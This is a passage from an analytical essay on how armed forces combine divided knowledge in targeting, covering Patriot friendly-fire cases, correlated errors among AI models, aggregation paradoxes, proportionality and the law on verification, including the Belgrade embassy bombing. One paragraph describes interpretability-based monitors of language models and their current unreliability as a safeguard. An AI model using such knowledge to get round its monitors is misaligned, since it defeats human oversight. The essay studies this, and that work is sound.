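*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, supports certification for a related reason. It treats brittle and opaque software as a problem for designers, because the people who receive a finished weapon can do little about it. Certification before the government awards a contract would reveal these weaknesses while the designers can still fix them.

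This is a sensible use of expertise, and it would reduce how much the operator has to notice. But, as Cummings admits, engineers do not know how to test learned systems for all the errors they might make, especially in conditions nobody foresaw.

Comparing the classifier's average error rate with people's can also mislead. Suppose operators mistake 3 trucks in 100 for radar vehicles in any weather, while the classifier mistakes 1 in 100 in clear air and 20 in 100 in dust. If 5 percent of launches take place in dust, the classifier's average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2 in 100. That is better than the operators' average, but in dust the classifier makes nearly seven times as many mistakes as they do. A certificate would have to require the classifier to outperform people in each important condition, which again assumes that somebody knows what those conditions are.

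A certified weapon can also reliably hit the wrong building if it is given the wrong coordinates. Proof that a missile hits its coordinates would not have protected the school in Minab. Cummings accepts that people make mistakes when they choose targets, but says it is then clear who is accountable. The slow and mostly secret investigation of the Minab strike suggests that accountability can be far from clear.

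### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning from a mission on March 22. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot's crew fired in self-defense. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, attributed the shooting to several factors, including the failure of the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly and the Patriot's overly wide criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident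 Summary* adds that the crew's training and the battery's working on its own contributed. The crew had about a minute to decide. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The British inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if this crew had waited.

Commanders then tried to add a check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that a Patriot in automatic mode could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this failed. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile homed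 in on a US Navy F-18 while searching for the nonexistent target.

Like dust and loaded trucks, the order and the automatic mode were dangerous only in combination. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what the order would do in that mode, and a test certificate for the missile would not have helped with either problem.

### Warnings before the war

People in the armed forces already knew much about the system's weaknesses. Studies that Hawley worked on before the Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that its software was too "brittle" for automatic use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Units were first instructed not to use the automatic mode. After the Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.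 Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about this reliance, but it had no effect.

The problem of identifying friendly aircraft was even better known. GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that crews had positively identified too few aircraft in past exercises and tests in the region. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, said that joint tests had already revealed related communications problems in the early 1990s. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, had seen the same poor performance in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

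Other weaknesses may have remained unknown for lack of testing. The missile that hit the F-18 was a new type, the PAC-3. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the Army had tested the PAC-3 only four times under conditions resembling combat. Even if all four tests had succeeded, the failure rate could still have been about 50 percent.

The crews heard little of this. According to Hawley, the Army taught them to trust the system without question, shortened their training after 1991 and drilled them in fixed procedures. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the general who asked for a review in 2004 was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation".

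Hardwig argues that people may defer to an expert when they have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. The crews may have had such reasons, since their instructors told them that the system was reliable. But the Army had test results that counted against what the instructors said, so Hardwig's argument does not justify the crews' trust. Their trust was understandable, and most of the fault lies with the people who had the results and encouraged it anyway.

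### More operator control or better operators

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 allied flights in 30 days and only nine attacking ballistic missiles that the Patriots had to engage. With so many friendly aircraft in view of some 60 batteries, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which would look excellent in a certification report. But by Hawley's count the Patriots made only 11 engagements, and 2 of those were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs this second rate, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are around as well as on the software.

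The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training, and repairs to the identification system. A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the board had confirmed that the Patriot performed as designed. That may be true, but the largely automatic design was part of the problem.

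Hawley is less confident that putting operators back in charge will work. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute, and a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and to practice on hard and unfamiliar cases. He also wants designers to test early versions with real users. The Army changed its training after 2003, and crews now learn how to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017, similar mistakes were still happening in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

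Hawley's account is stronger because he wrote a warning 11 years before the accidents. A member of the Army's investigation told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. Warnings look clearer afterward, and Hawley says that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make much better than their timing or number, but knowing the kind would have been enough to change what the crews learned.

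### Knowledge held by contractors and lost with staff

Hawley's paper went unpublished in 1992, and he moved on to other projects. When the general asked for help in 2004, the laboratory's director turned to Hawley, who still had the paper. If he had retired, the Army would have had to work out much of its content again.

Some knowledge never belongs to the armed forces. Hawley once happened to ask an engineer at the Patriot's main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode came from, and learned that it was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had less need than Patriot to avoid mistaken shots, because few friendly aircraft fly at the edge of space and a mistaken shot is a small risk compared with a nuclear strike. Hawley thinks the Army never fully grasped this difference between the two systems.

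The contractor may be the only one who knows which pictures its engineers used to train a learned classifier and what they changed in the last update. Unless the contract gives the government access to this information, a military tester can measure how often the classifier fails but may struggle to find out why. The Government Accountability Office described a similar dependence in 2023, when it found that the military's limited access to technical data was holding back its efforts to maintain the F-35 fighter without contractors.

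Secrecy has much the same effect. After a test that ended in January 2013, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found Patriot training still inadequate for complex engagements and put the details of the system's performance in a classified report. A few years later, it warned that the problems in that report could also affect the next version of Patriot if the Army did not correct them. The crews who use a weapon need to know its weaknesses, even though there are good reasons to hide them from an enemy.

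In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered this office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said the office duplicated other work and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but the office was set up to be independent of the services that buy the weapons, and independence is one of the things Goldman tells laypeople to look for. People who had followed a weapon through several versions would also have remembered which old problems to check. Their reports remain, but as with the note about the school in Minab, someone has to know there is a reason to look at them.

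### Failures that nobody can explain

All of this knowledge existed somewhere, and better contracts, wider clearances or a telephone call could have brought it to the people who needed it. Other knowledge is missing because nobody has it yet, though some of it is easier to get than it seems. For example, nobody knows the classifier's error rate in dust, but a tester could measure it with some trucks on a dusty road.

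Learning every way the classifier might fail is much harder. Engineers write conventional software line by line, so they can usually trace a mistake to a rule, as investigators did with the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) points out that in newer systems a similar mistake may lie in the training data and the model's weights, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. No single weight represents a rule such as "tall loads look like antennas", so the mistake is harder to trace.

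Cummings gives the example of a vision model that recognized a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in normal positions but misidentified them in unusual ones, such as when the bus was on its side. Engineers could not predict when this would happen. Vision models have improved a great deal since she wrote in 2019, so such mistakes are rarer, but that does not mean engineers can now list the ones that remain.

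Researchers in *interpretability* try to explain what happens inside learned models, with mixed progress. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team was turning from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A munition's classifier is far smaller than the large language models this work concerns and may be easier to study, but an engineer who finds one cause of failure still can't promise that it is the only one.

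So F4, the engineer's account of what makes the classifier fail, was found by luck, and a commander should treat any such account as incomplete. Trusting others can't make up for what is missing, because there is no expert who knows the rest. The commander can only limit the damage, by using the munition only in conditions close to the tested ones or by adding a check that would fail for different reasons, such as a receiver that detects radar signals.

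### How much the commander has to understand

People need some knowledge of their own to trust others well. Pritchard's *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* (2022) describes a scientist who relies on a colleague's readings of the laboratory equipment. She gains knowledge from these readings partly because she knows the colleague's record and is familiar enough with the procedure to notice an obvious error. If she believed whatever number she was given, she would not gain knowledge even when it was correct.

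By this standard, a commander who hears that the error rate is 2 in 100 and doesn't think to ask about the weather is not yet trusting the tester in the right way. The commander needs to know that an error rate holds only under certain conditions, and that dust might not be one of them, but doesn't need to know how the classifier works.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests how commanders could learn this. She compares autonomous weapons to medical care for patients who can no longer decide for themselves, and who may have written down their wishes beforehand. Commanders would work with a system during development, exercises and trials. In simulations, they could slow down fast decisions or speed up slow ones until a person can follow them. They would then authorize in advance what the system may do in an operation. A commander who had watched the munition dive at a truck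 in a simulated dust storm would probably write a limit on dust into the authorization, but someone must first think to simulate a dust storm.

Such experience comes closer to the understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires. A commander with only the certificate would not meet this condition, even if every figure on it were correct. The F-18 case supports their view. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" had a reliable expert, but he needed to understand at that moment how his order would interact with the automatic mode, and there was no time to ask.

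But commanders should not be required to understand everything they rely on, because they would then have to give up almost all modern equipment or act on half-understood theories of their own. Justified trust is enough for a fact like the error rate, as long as commanders are also told the conditions under which it holds and someone can check those conditions before the launch. Noticing that a situation no longer meets those conditions requires understanding, so either the person who can stop the attack must have it, or someone who does must be close enough to speak up in time.

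The second premise can therefore be false in a well-organized attack, where one commander knows enough through other people. It is true of the radar attack, where the warning cannot reach the commander and nobody has measured the risk. A commander in that position can still ask every specialist, "In what conditions have you not tried this?" The tester could answer "dust" without knowing why dust matters, and that would be reason enough to call the engineer.

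## Combining partial judgements into one decision

A commander who can trust every specialist still has to combine their reports into one decision. Several good findings can still make a weak case for an attack, and several checks can be little more reliable than one. The strength of the combined judgement depends largely on whether the people involved could have made mistakes independently of each other.

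### Five findings that must all be right

Suppose the commander of the radar attack hears from everyone, and the case for launching holds only if the findings on F1 to F5 are all correct. If each finding is right 95 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.77

So nearly one such case in four contains at least one mistake, although each specialist is wrong only one time in 20. To make the whole set 95 percent reliable, each finding would have to be right about 99 percent of the time. This is easy to miss on an approval form. If every specialist signs that they are at least 90 percent sure of their own finding, the chance that all five findings are right may be only 59 percent.

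Some mistakes do no harm. If the latest image is eight days old instead of nine, the trucks are in no more danger. The 77 percent measures how often the whole picture is right, which does not directly measure how often a driver dies.

The mistakes may also have a common cause. If the five findings were always right or wrong together, all five would be right 95 percent of the time rather than 77. But when they were wrong, none would contradict another, so the commander would have no sign of a problem. Shared causes therefore make a long chain of findings less likely to contain a mistake, but make mistakes much harder to catch.

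### Two checkers and one old record

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of the errors in target records, and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But if both miss errors because they read the same outdated record, they miss the same ones, and the pair still misses 10 percent.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose everyone who relies on the record misses the same 8 percent of errors, and each checker also misses about 2.2 percent of the rest through carelessness. Each checker then again misses 10 percent in all.

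| Number of checkers | Errors all of them miss, if independent | If the record hides 8% of errors | If the record causes every miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.04% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.00% | 10% |
| 10 | Practically none | 8.00% | 10% |

In the third column, even ten checkers together miss at least 8 percent of errors. Adding one person who misses 30 percent of errors, but works from a fresh image instead of the record, would cut the share missed from the first checker's 10 percent to 3 percent. That is a larger reduction than adding nine good checkers who all use the record.

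Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, the philosophers Dietrich and List (2004) object that jurors usually all see the same evidence, which may be misleading. Someone who knew that the defendant was guilty, and saw the first ten jurors vote "not guilty", would expect the eleventh to do the same. Dietrich and List prove that, in their model, a bigger jury gets better at interpreting the evidence, but its chance of a correct verdict can only approach the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

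For example, suppose a target folder points to the truth 90 percent of the time, and each reviewer interprets it correctly 80 percent of the time. One reviewer reaches the right answer in 74 percent of cases, a majority vote of three in 82 percent, and a majority vote of eleven in 89 percent. Adding more reviewers can't raise this above 90 percent. If the site was equally likely to be military or civilian to begin with, even a unanimous vote can't justify more than 90 percent confidence. A commander who wants 95 percent needs new evidence, such as an image taken that morning.

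Staff may believe they have a second source when they don't. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires commands to keep their no-strike lists of protected sites in MIDB, the same target database that still labeled the school in Minab as a military site. Comparing a target with the no-strike list catches some mistakes, such as a mixed-up coordinate. It is a weak check on an outdated label, because whatever kept analysts from relabeling a barracks as a school probably also kept the school off the list.

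Conversation can also remove the independence of reviewers' judgements, as early communication did in Hutchins's simulation. Reviewers can protect that independence with little effort by writing down their findings before they hear anyone else's.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Running several AI models may not give a staff independent checks, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. A user who compared two models' answers would therefore have noticed a disagreement in only about 40 percent of the cases where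 both were wrong.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second such model may catch a smaller share of them. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others, and found that a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. Software that reviews a target list drawn up by a similar model could likewise approve the mistakes the two share.

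Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together.

It is less clear how much of this agreement comes from the models themselves. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Two unrelated models that both fail on hard questions will agree more often than simple chance predicts. This is a fair objection to the measurements, but a shared mistake misleads a commander whatever its cause. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If the models share a mistake because they learned from the same data, a differently trained model may help, but if dust has blurred the picture,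 the staff need a different sensor.

These experiments used exam questions, résumés and forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about targeting. Still, they shift the burden of proof to anyone who counts two models as two independent checks. That person should first test both models on the same difficult images and record how often both fail on the same image.

### Three reviewers who accept the reasons and reject the attack

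Adding up the answers of even independent and sensible reviewers can produce a muddled result. Suppose three reviewers agree that the munition should be launched only if the radar vehicle is there and the munition will spare the trucks.

| Reviewer | The radar vehicle is there | The munition will spare the trucks | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
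| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is consistent, but a majority thinks the vehicle is there, a majority thinks the trucks are safe, and a majority opposes launching. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which Pettit used in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* to show that the ideal of group deliberation is ambiguous. The members could debate the reasons and then each vote on the conclusion, which here stops the attack, or they could vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, which permits it.

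In *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005), Christian List treats combining partial judgements as a problem about what groups can know. On his approach, a group forms a view through an *aggregation procedure*, a rule that turns its members' judgements into a group judgement, so whether the group knows anything depends partly on the rule.

Majority voting isn't the only rule that runs into trouble. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected statements like these, no rule can always give the group complete and consistent judgments while meeting all of these conditions:

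- It works for every consistent combination of views that the members might hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It decides each statement only by the members' views on that statement, and in the same way for all of them.

A group therefore has to give something up. It can treat the statements differently by voting only on the premises or only on the conclusion. It can let one member decide everything, or it can make no judgement unless everyone agrees. It can also assign each premise to specialists and derive the conclusion from their answers, which List calls a distributed premise-based procedure. This last rule is closest to how a targeting staff works.

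It also has the drawback that the outcome can depend on who gets which question, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the staff ask only the second reviewer about the vehicle and only the third about the trucks. Both say yes, and the munition is launched, although each would have opposed the launch because of an objection on the other's subject. Three of the six ways to assign the two questions to two of the three reviewers lead to a launch.

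### How well each procedure finds the truth

List then asks which rule is most likely to be right. In one of his models, a conclusion is true exactly when all its premises are true. Every member judges each premise correctly with the same probability *r*, whether the premise is true or false, and all these judgments are independent.

A person who judges each of two premises correctly with probability *r* recognizes a true conclusion with probability *r*<sup>2</sup>, because both judgments must be right. That probability is more than half only if *r* is above about 0.71. If *r* is 0.6, each member accepts a true conclusion only 36 percent of the time, so a large group that votes on the conclusion will almost always reject it, even when it is true. If the group votes on each premise instead, then as it grows it becomes nearly certain to get both premises right, and therefore the conclusion.

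The choice is less one-sided for targeting boards because they are small. The figures below use List's assumptions for three reviewers who are each right about a premise 80 percent of the time. The last row instead uses two specialists, one for each premise, who are each right 90 percent of the time.

| Procedure | Launches when both premises are true | Launches when the vehicle is there but the trucks are in danger |
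|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 64% | 16% |
| Three vote on each premise | 80% | 9% |
| Three vote on the launch | 70% | 7% |
| Three must agree on the launch | 26% | 0.4% |
| One specialist for each premise | 81% | 9% |

A board that votes on the premises approves more of the justified attacks, but also more of the wrong ones, than a board that votes on the launch itself. List considers voting directly on the conclusion, here the launch, attractive only for a group that mainly wants to avoid wrongly accepting it. This is roughly what people want from a board that approves attacks, although missing a justified attack can also do harm, since the battery may then shoot at the friendly aircraft.

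For warnings, the same arithmetic supports the opposite method. The conclusion "the trucks are in danger" follows from the operator's fact and the engineer's together. Reviewers who vote directly on whether there is danger will overlook it more often than a group that decides each fact separately and then draws the conclusion. It would therefore make sense to derive warnings from the specialists' separate answers, but to approve a launch only if reviewers who have seen all the answers support the launch itself.

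The specialists in the table do about as well as three generalists because they are more reliable. In larger groups, List's calculations show that dividing the work can improve decisions even when specialists are only modestly better than everyone else. If 50 people who are right 60 percent of the time split into two teams of 25, each specializing in one premise, the group decides more accurately once specialization raises their reliability above about 64 percent. With four premises and 52 people, the threshold is 69 percent.

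Rabinowicz and Bovens found that voting on the premises is clearly better if the group must be right for the right reasons, but that voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable if only the outcome counts. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) reached a similar result about reasons in a more general model, and warned that voting on the premises is not always easy to carry out. For weapons, reasons matter because staff face similar decisions again. Reviewers who cancel today's launch because they wrongly think the vehicle has left will protect the drivers today, but they may launch into the same dust tomorrow when they see the vehicle.

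*Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma* (Alabert, Farré and Montes, 2023) looks for the best decision rule according to a numerical criterion. To use such a criterion, armed forces would first have to decide how many missed attacks they would accept to prevent one wrong attack, which is a moral question.

These results all have limits that matter for the radar attack. List's calculations assume independent judgments, so they are less reliable when people work from a shared record, just as a second checker adds less protection when both checkers use the same record. The calculations also assume that somebody has listed the premises, so if the form has no line about dust, there will be no answers about dust for any procedure to combine.

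### Whether the weighing can be divided

The statements discussed so far are either true or false, but the law of war also requires another kind of judgment, about *proportionality*. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A staff can easily have one team estimate the harm and another estimate the advantage, but it is less clear that anyone can combine the two estimates without understanding both.

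Someone has to consider expected harm and military advantage together, partly because "excessive" describes a relation between them. Nobody can judge whether five expected deaths are excessive without knowing what the attack would achieve, and there is no common unit for drivers' deaths and blinded radars. Another reason is that changing the plan can change both harm and advantage. Suppose the dust will settle in an hour and the friendly aircraft will not pass for three hours. If the team estimating harm knows only that waiting would protect the drivers, and the team estimating advantage knows only that there is time to wait, neither has grounds to recommend a delay. Only someone who knows both facts will notice that waiting would make the attack much safer with almost no loss of military advantage.

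Combining scores for harm and advantage separately would not solve the problem even if a common scale existed, because the discursive dilemma also arises with numerical scores. Three officers might each rate harm and advantage from 0 to 10 and regard an attack as disproportionate when harm is higher. Suppose their scores for harm and advantage, respectively, are 8 and 7, 3 and 2, and 1 and 9. Two of the three find the attack disproportionate, but the median scores are 3 for harm and 7 for advantage, so a staff that used the medians would report a four-point margin in favor of attacking.

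Armed forces already divide the work of judging proportionality. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the commands to present the collateral damage estimate to support the commander's evaluation of proportionality. French doctrine from 2014, published by the joint doctrine center CICDE, calls the estimate "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2022) argues that military institutions have a moral duty, whenever possible, to help commanders predict the good and the harm that an attack will do. Using specialists is usually the best way to provide that help.

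This reply is convincing about the estimates, but it doesn't show that the weighing can be divided. In each of these arrangements, a commander still compares the two sides at the end.

The estimates of military advantage and civilian harm are also less independent than they look. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) names proportionality as one of three decisions for which commanders need to understand intelligence analysis (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war). If analysts mistake a block of apartments for part of a barracks, destroying it seems to bring a larger military advantage, and the estimate of harm leaves out the families inside. One wrong label thus distorts both estimates in favor of the attack. A commander who receives reports from two teams may mistake them for independent support.

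### A judgment or a signature

The commander first has to understand what the estimate of harm leaves out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that their method does not account for secondary explosions or for civilians whose presence nobody can predict, such as people in passing cars. It also assumes that weapons work as designed. In the radar attack, an analyst could therefore follow the method perfectly and report a low estimate from which the commander would learn almost nothing about the danger to the trucks.

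The commander also needs to know the specific advantage expected from the attack, such as "The battery can't guide its missiles while our aircraft pass this afternoon." A label like "Air defense: high priority" gives only a category. With the specific description, the commander can weigh the advantage, see that the attack will be worth much less tomorrow, and ask whether there is another way to get the same advantage, such as sending the aircraft along a different route.

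American forces used to set casualty cut-off values, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack needed approval from a higher level. These values took no account of an attack's military gain. With a limit of ten, the local commander decides on an attack expected to kill nine people for a trivial gain, while one expected to kill eleven for a very large gain goes up the chain. The cut-off therefore determines only who weighs the harm against the gain. The Pentagon dropped these values in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, defended them in Defense Daily as a way to force a conversation about civilian deaths. That is a good argument for having some trigger for higher review, provided that the conversation takes place and officers don't come to treat deaths below the cut-off as approved in advance.

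Software raises the same worry. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research center in The Hague, connects AI in targeting with concerns about human cognition and accountability. According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock concluded in 2023 that decision-support systems lacked the capacity for the contextual and value-based judgments that proportionality requires. Models have become far more capable since then, so an argument based on what they can't do may not last. A stronger argument is that somebody has to answer for how many lives a military advantage is worth, and a commander who adopts a system's answer without understanding either the harm or the advantage can't explain why it was right.

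Time limits how carefully a commander can combine partial judgements. A commander who had to weigh 1,000 attacks in a 12-hour shift would have about 43 seconds for each, which is enough to read a summary but hardly enough to question it.

The commander's decision has to depend on what the specialists found, though the commander does not have to repeat their work. On the Vincennes, the decision to fire did not depend on the recorded altitude. Armed forces could test for this dependence in exercises by giving a commander the same file twice, some weeks apart, with the expected deaths raised from one to twenty and everything else unchanged. A commander who approves both without comment, and can't say how many deaths would have been too many, is probably signing without weighing the specialists' findings.

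## What the law counts as an organization's knowledge

Suppose the munition kills a truck driver, and the commander says afterward that nobody had mentioned dust. A lawyer then has to decide what to count as known. Under the law of war, the test is mostly what the people who planned the attack could and should have found out. In cases against companies, some American courts have gone further and let juries add together what different employees knew.

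### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the weapon and method. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but according to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026), it accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law.

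The Pentagon's position on verification used to be less clear. An older post in Just Security criticized the department's Law of War Manual, then 1,236 pages long, for never discussing the verification rule. Since a 2023 revision, the manual has described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

"Feasible" means practicable at the time and in the circumstances. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty adds that planners must ask for more information if they have even a slight doubt.

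In the radar attack, the facts about the vehicle (F1 and F2) matter for verifying the target. The facts about the classifier, the dust and the trucks (F3 to F5) matter for choosing the weapon and the method. Judging proportionality requires knowing the commander's purpose (F6). A commander who confirms that the radar vehicle is still beside the road has therefore done only part of what Article 57 requires.

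The article regulates planners' effort more than their knowledge. Planners comply with it if they check everything they reasonably can, even if a decoy fools them, but not if they guess right without checking.

### Whether another agency's files are available

When they joined the treaty, several states declared how they would judge a commander's decisions. The British declaration refers to information "from all sources which is reasonably available to them at the relevant time". Austria's narrower declaration refers to information "actually available". Suppose nobody has a recent image of a building, but a satellite could take one within the hour. That image is arguably available in the British sense but not in the Austrian one. Either way, planners who don't order it may have failed to do everything feasible.

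The American manual requires people to act in good faith on "the information available to them at the time". Kumar contrasts this with Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Netherlands and France, which have interpreted the duty as requiring accurate intelligence about protected sites and civilian movements before an attack.

Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that attackers must gather as much relevant information as possible beforehand, but must be judged on the information they had when they decided. Without the duty to gather information, planners could protect themselves by staying ignorant.

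The declarations don't settle whether "available" information includes what another agency holds. "From all sources" suggests that it does, while "to them" suggests a limit. If other agencies' files never counted, a state could reduce its duties by splitting its intelligence service in two, but if they always counted, a lieutenant would have to answer for every file in the government. The most reasonable reading is probably that information counts if the person could have obtained it with ordinary effort in the time they had.

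What a person can achieve with ordinary effort depends on their rank. Kumar quotes commentators who conclude that the duty to obtain information can extend up the chain of command "to potentially the highest levels", because a senior commander can take measures that a junior one can't. In the radar attack, the operator may have no way to contact the engineer. But whoever bought the munition could have required the manufacturer to list the conditions in which the classifier fails, and could have put the list in the operator's manual.

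A commander who attacks from a distance, and so depends on intelligence services, must still assess how reliable their information is, according to the Red Cross commentary cited in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026).

### What a commander had reason to know

A separate set of rules makes a commander responsible for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew about, or had reason to know about, and did not prevent or punish. These rules apply to an attack on a mistaken target only by analogy, but they contain the most careful legal account of what counts as a commander's knowledge.

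In 2001, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia explained "had reason to know" in an appeal about the Čelebići prison camp. A commander has reason to know if information available to them puts them on notice that subordinates may be committing crimes. The information can be quite general, and the commander need not have read it. But under this test a commander is not responsible merely for failing to look for information.

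The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, applies a "should have known" standard to military commanders. In 2009 judges of that court read this as covering commanders who negligently fail to find out. The statute sets a more lenient test for civilian superiors, who must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, though Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes this as the test for commanders. The United States has not joined the court.

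The two tests can give different answers about the radar attack. If page 40 of the target folder has a warning against using the munition over traffic in dust, the commander has reason to know of the danger even without opening the folder. Lackey denies that the unopened letter in her example is knowledge, but such a letter would give a commander reason to know. If the folder contains no warning, the commander has no reason to know under the Čelebići test, but a court might still say that the commander should have asked.

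### How the CIA located the wrong building in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to a House of Representatives committee that July.

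The CIA had proposed the target and had the right street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates. Officers consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None showed the directorate or the embassy's current location. An officer estimated the target's position from the known locations of other addresses, using a land navigation technique that soldiers learn and that is only approximate. The officer settled on a building about 300 meters from the right one, and the CIA passed on precise coordinates for it.

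Several later checks failed to catch the error. The embassy had moved in 1996, and American officials had visited it at its new site, but nobody had entered the move in the targeting databases. A search for protected buildings near the coordinates therefore turned up no embassy. Other reviewers compared the coordinates with a database entry based on the same wrong identification, a check Tenet called circular. Satellite images showed no flag or other sign that the building was an embassy.

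One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the directorate's headquarters. The officer told colleagues working on targets in Europe, and tried again after learning that the attack was close, but nobody who heard these doubts stopped the attack. The officer had no idea that the building was an embassy.

So the American government had distributed knowledge of the mistake, much as the analyst and the planner did in the example of buildings A and B. The officials who had visited the embassy knew where it was, and the planners knew which coordinates the bomber would use. The doubting officer needed neither fact to see that something was wrong. A rule to stop an attack if there is any unresolved doubt about a building's identity could have saved the embassy, even if nobody had found out what the building was.

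China has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. The Observer reported in October 1999 that it was deliberate, which the American and British governments denied. If The Observer was right, the case is not evidence about divided knowledge. But the lawyers who reviewed the bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal treated it as a mistake.

### The report to the tribunal's prosecutor

In June 2000, a committee reported to the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's campaign and advised her not to open an investigation into the embassy bombing. The committee thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought it would be inappropriate to try to assign criminal responsibility to senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

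This is a fair conclusion about individuals. The crew could not have recognized an embassy at night from a bomber's altitude, and a general who receives a target from the CIA has some reason to trust it. But the committee did not ask what the CIA, the diplomats and the military reviewers knew between them, because its task was to advise on prosecuting individuals.

Elsewhere in the same report, cited by Völkerrechtsblog, the committee is more demanding and states that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. This comes close to a legal duty about organizational knowledge. But the committee added that a few failures do not prove a system inadequate if its precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases. An army could therefore satisfy the duty even if its database is wrong about one embassy.

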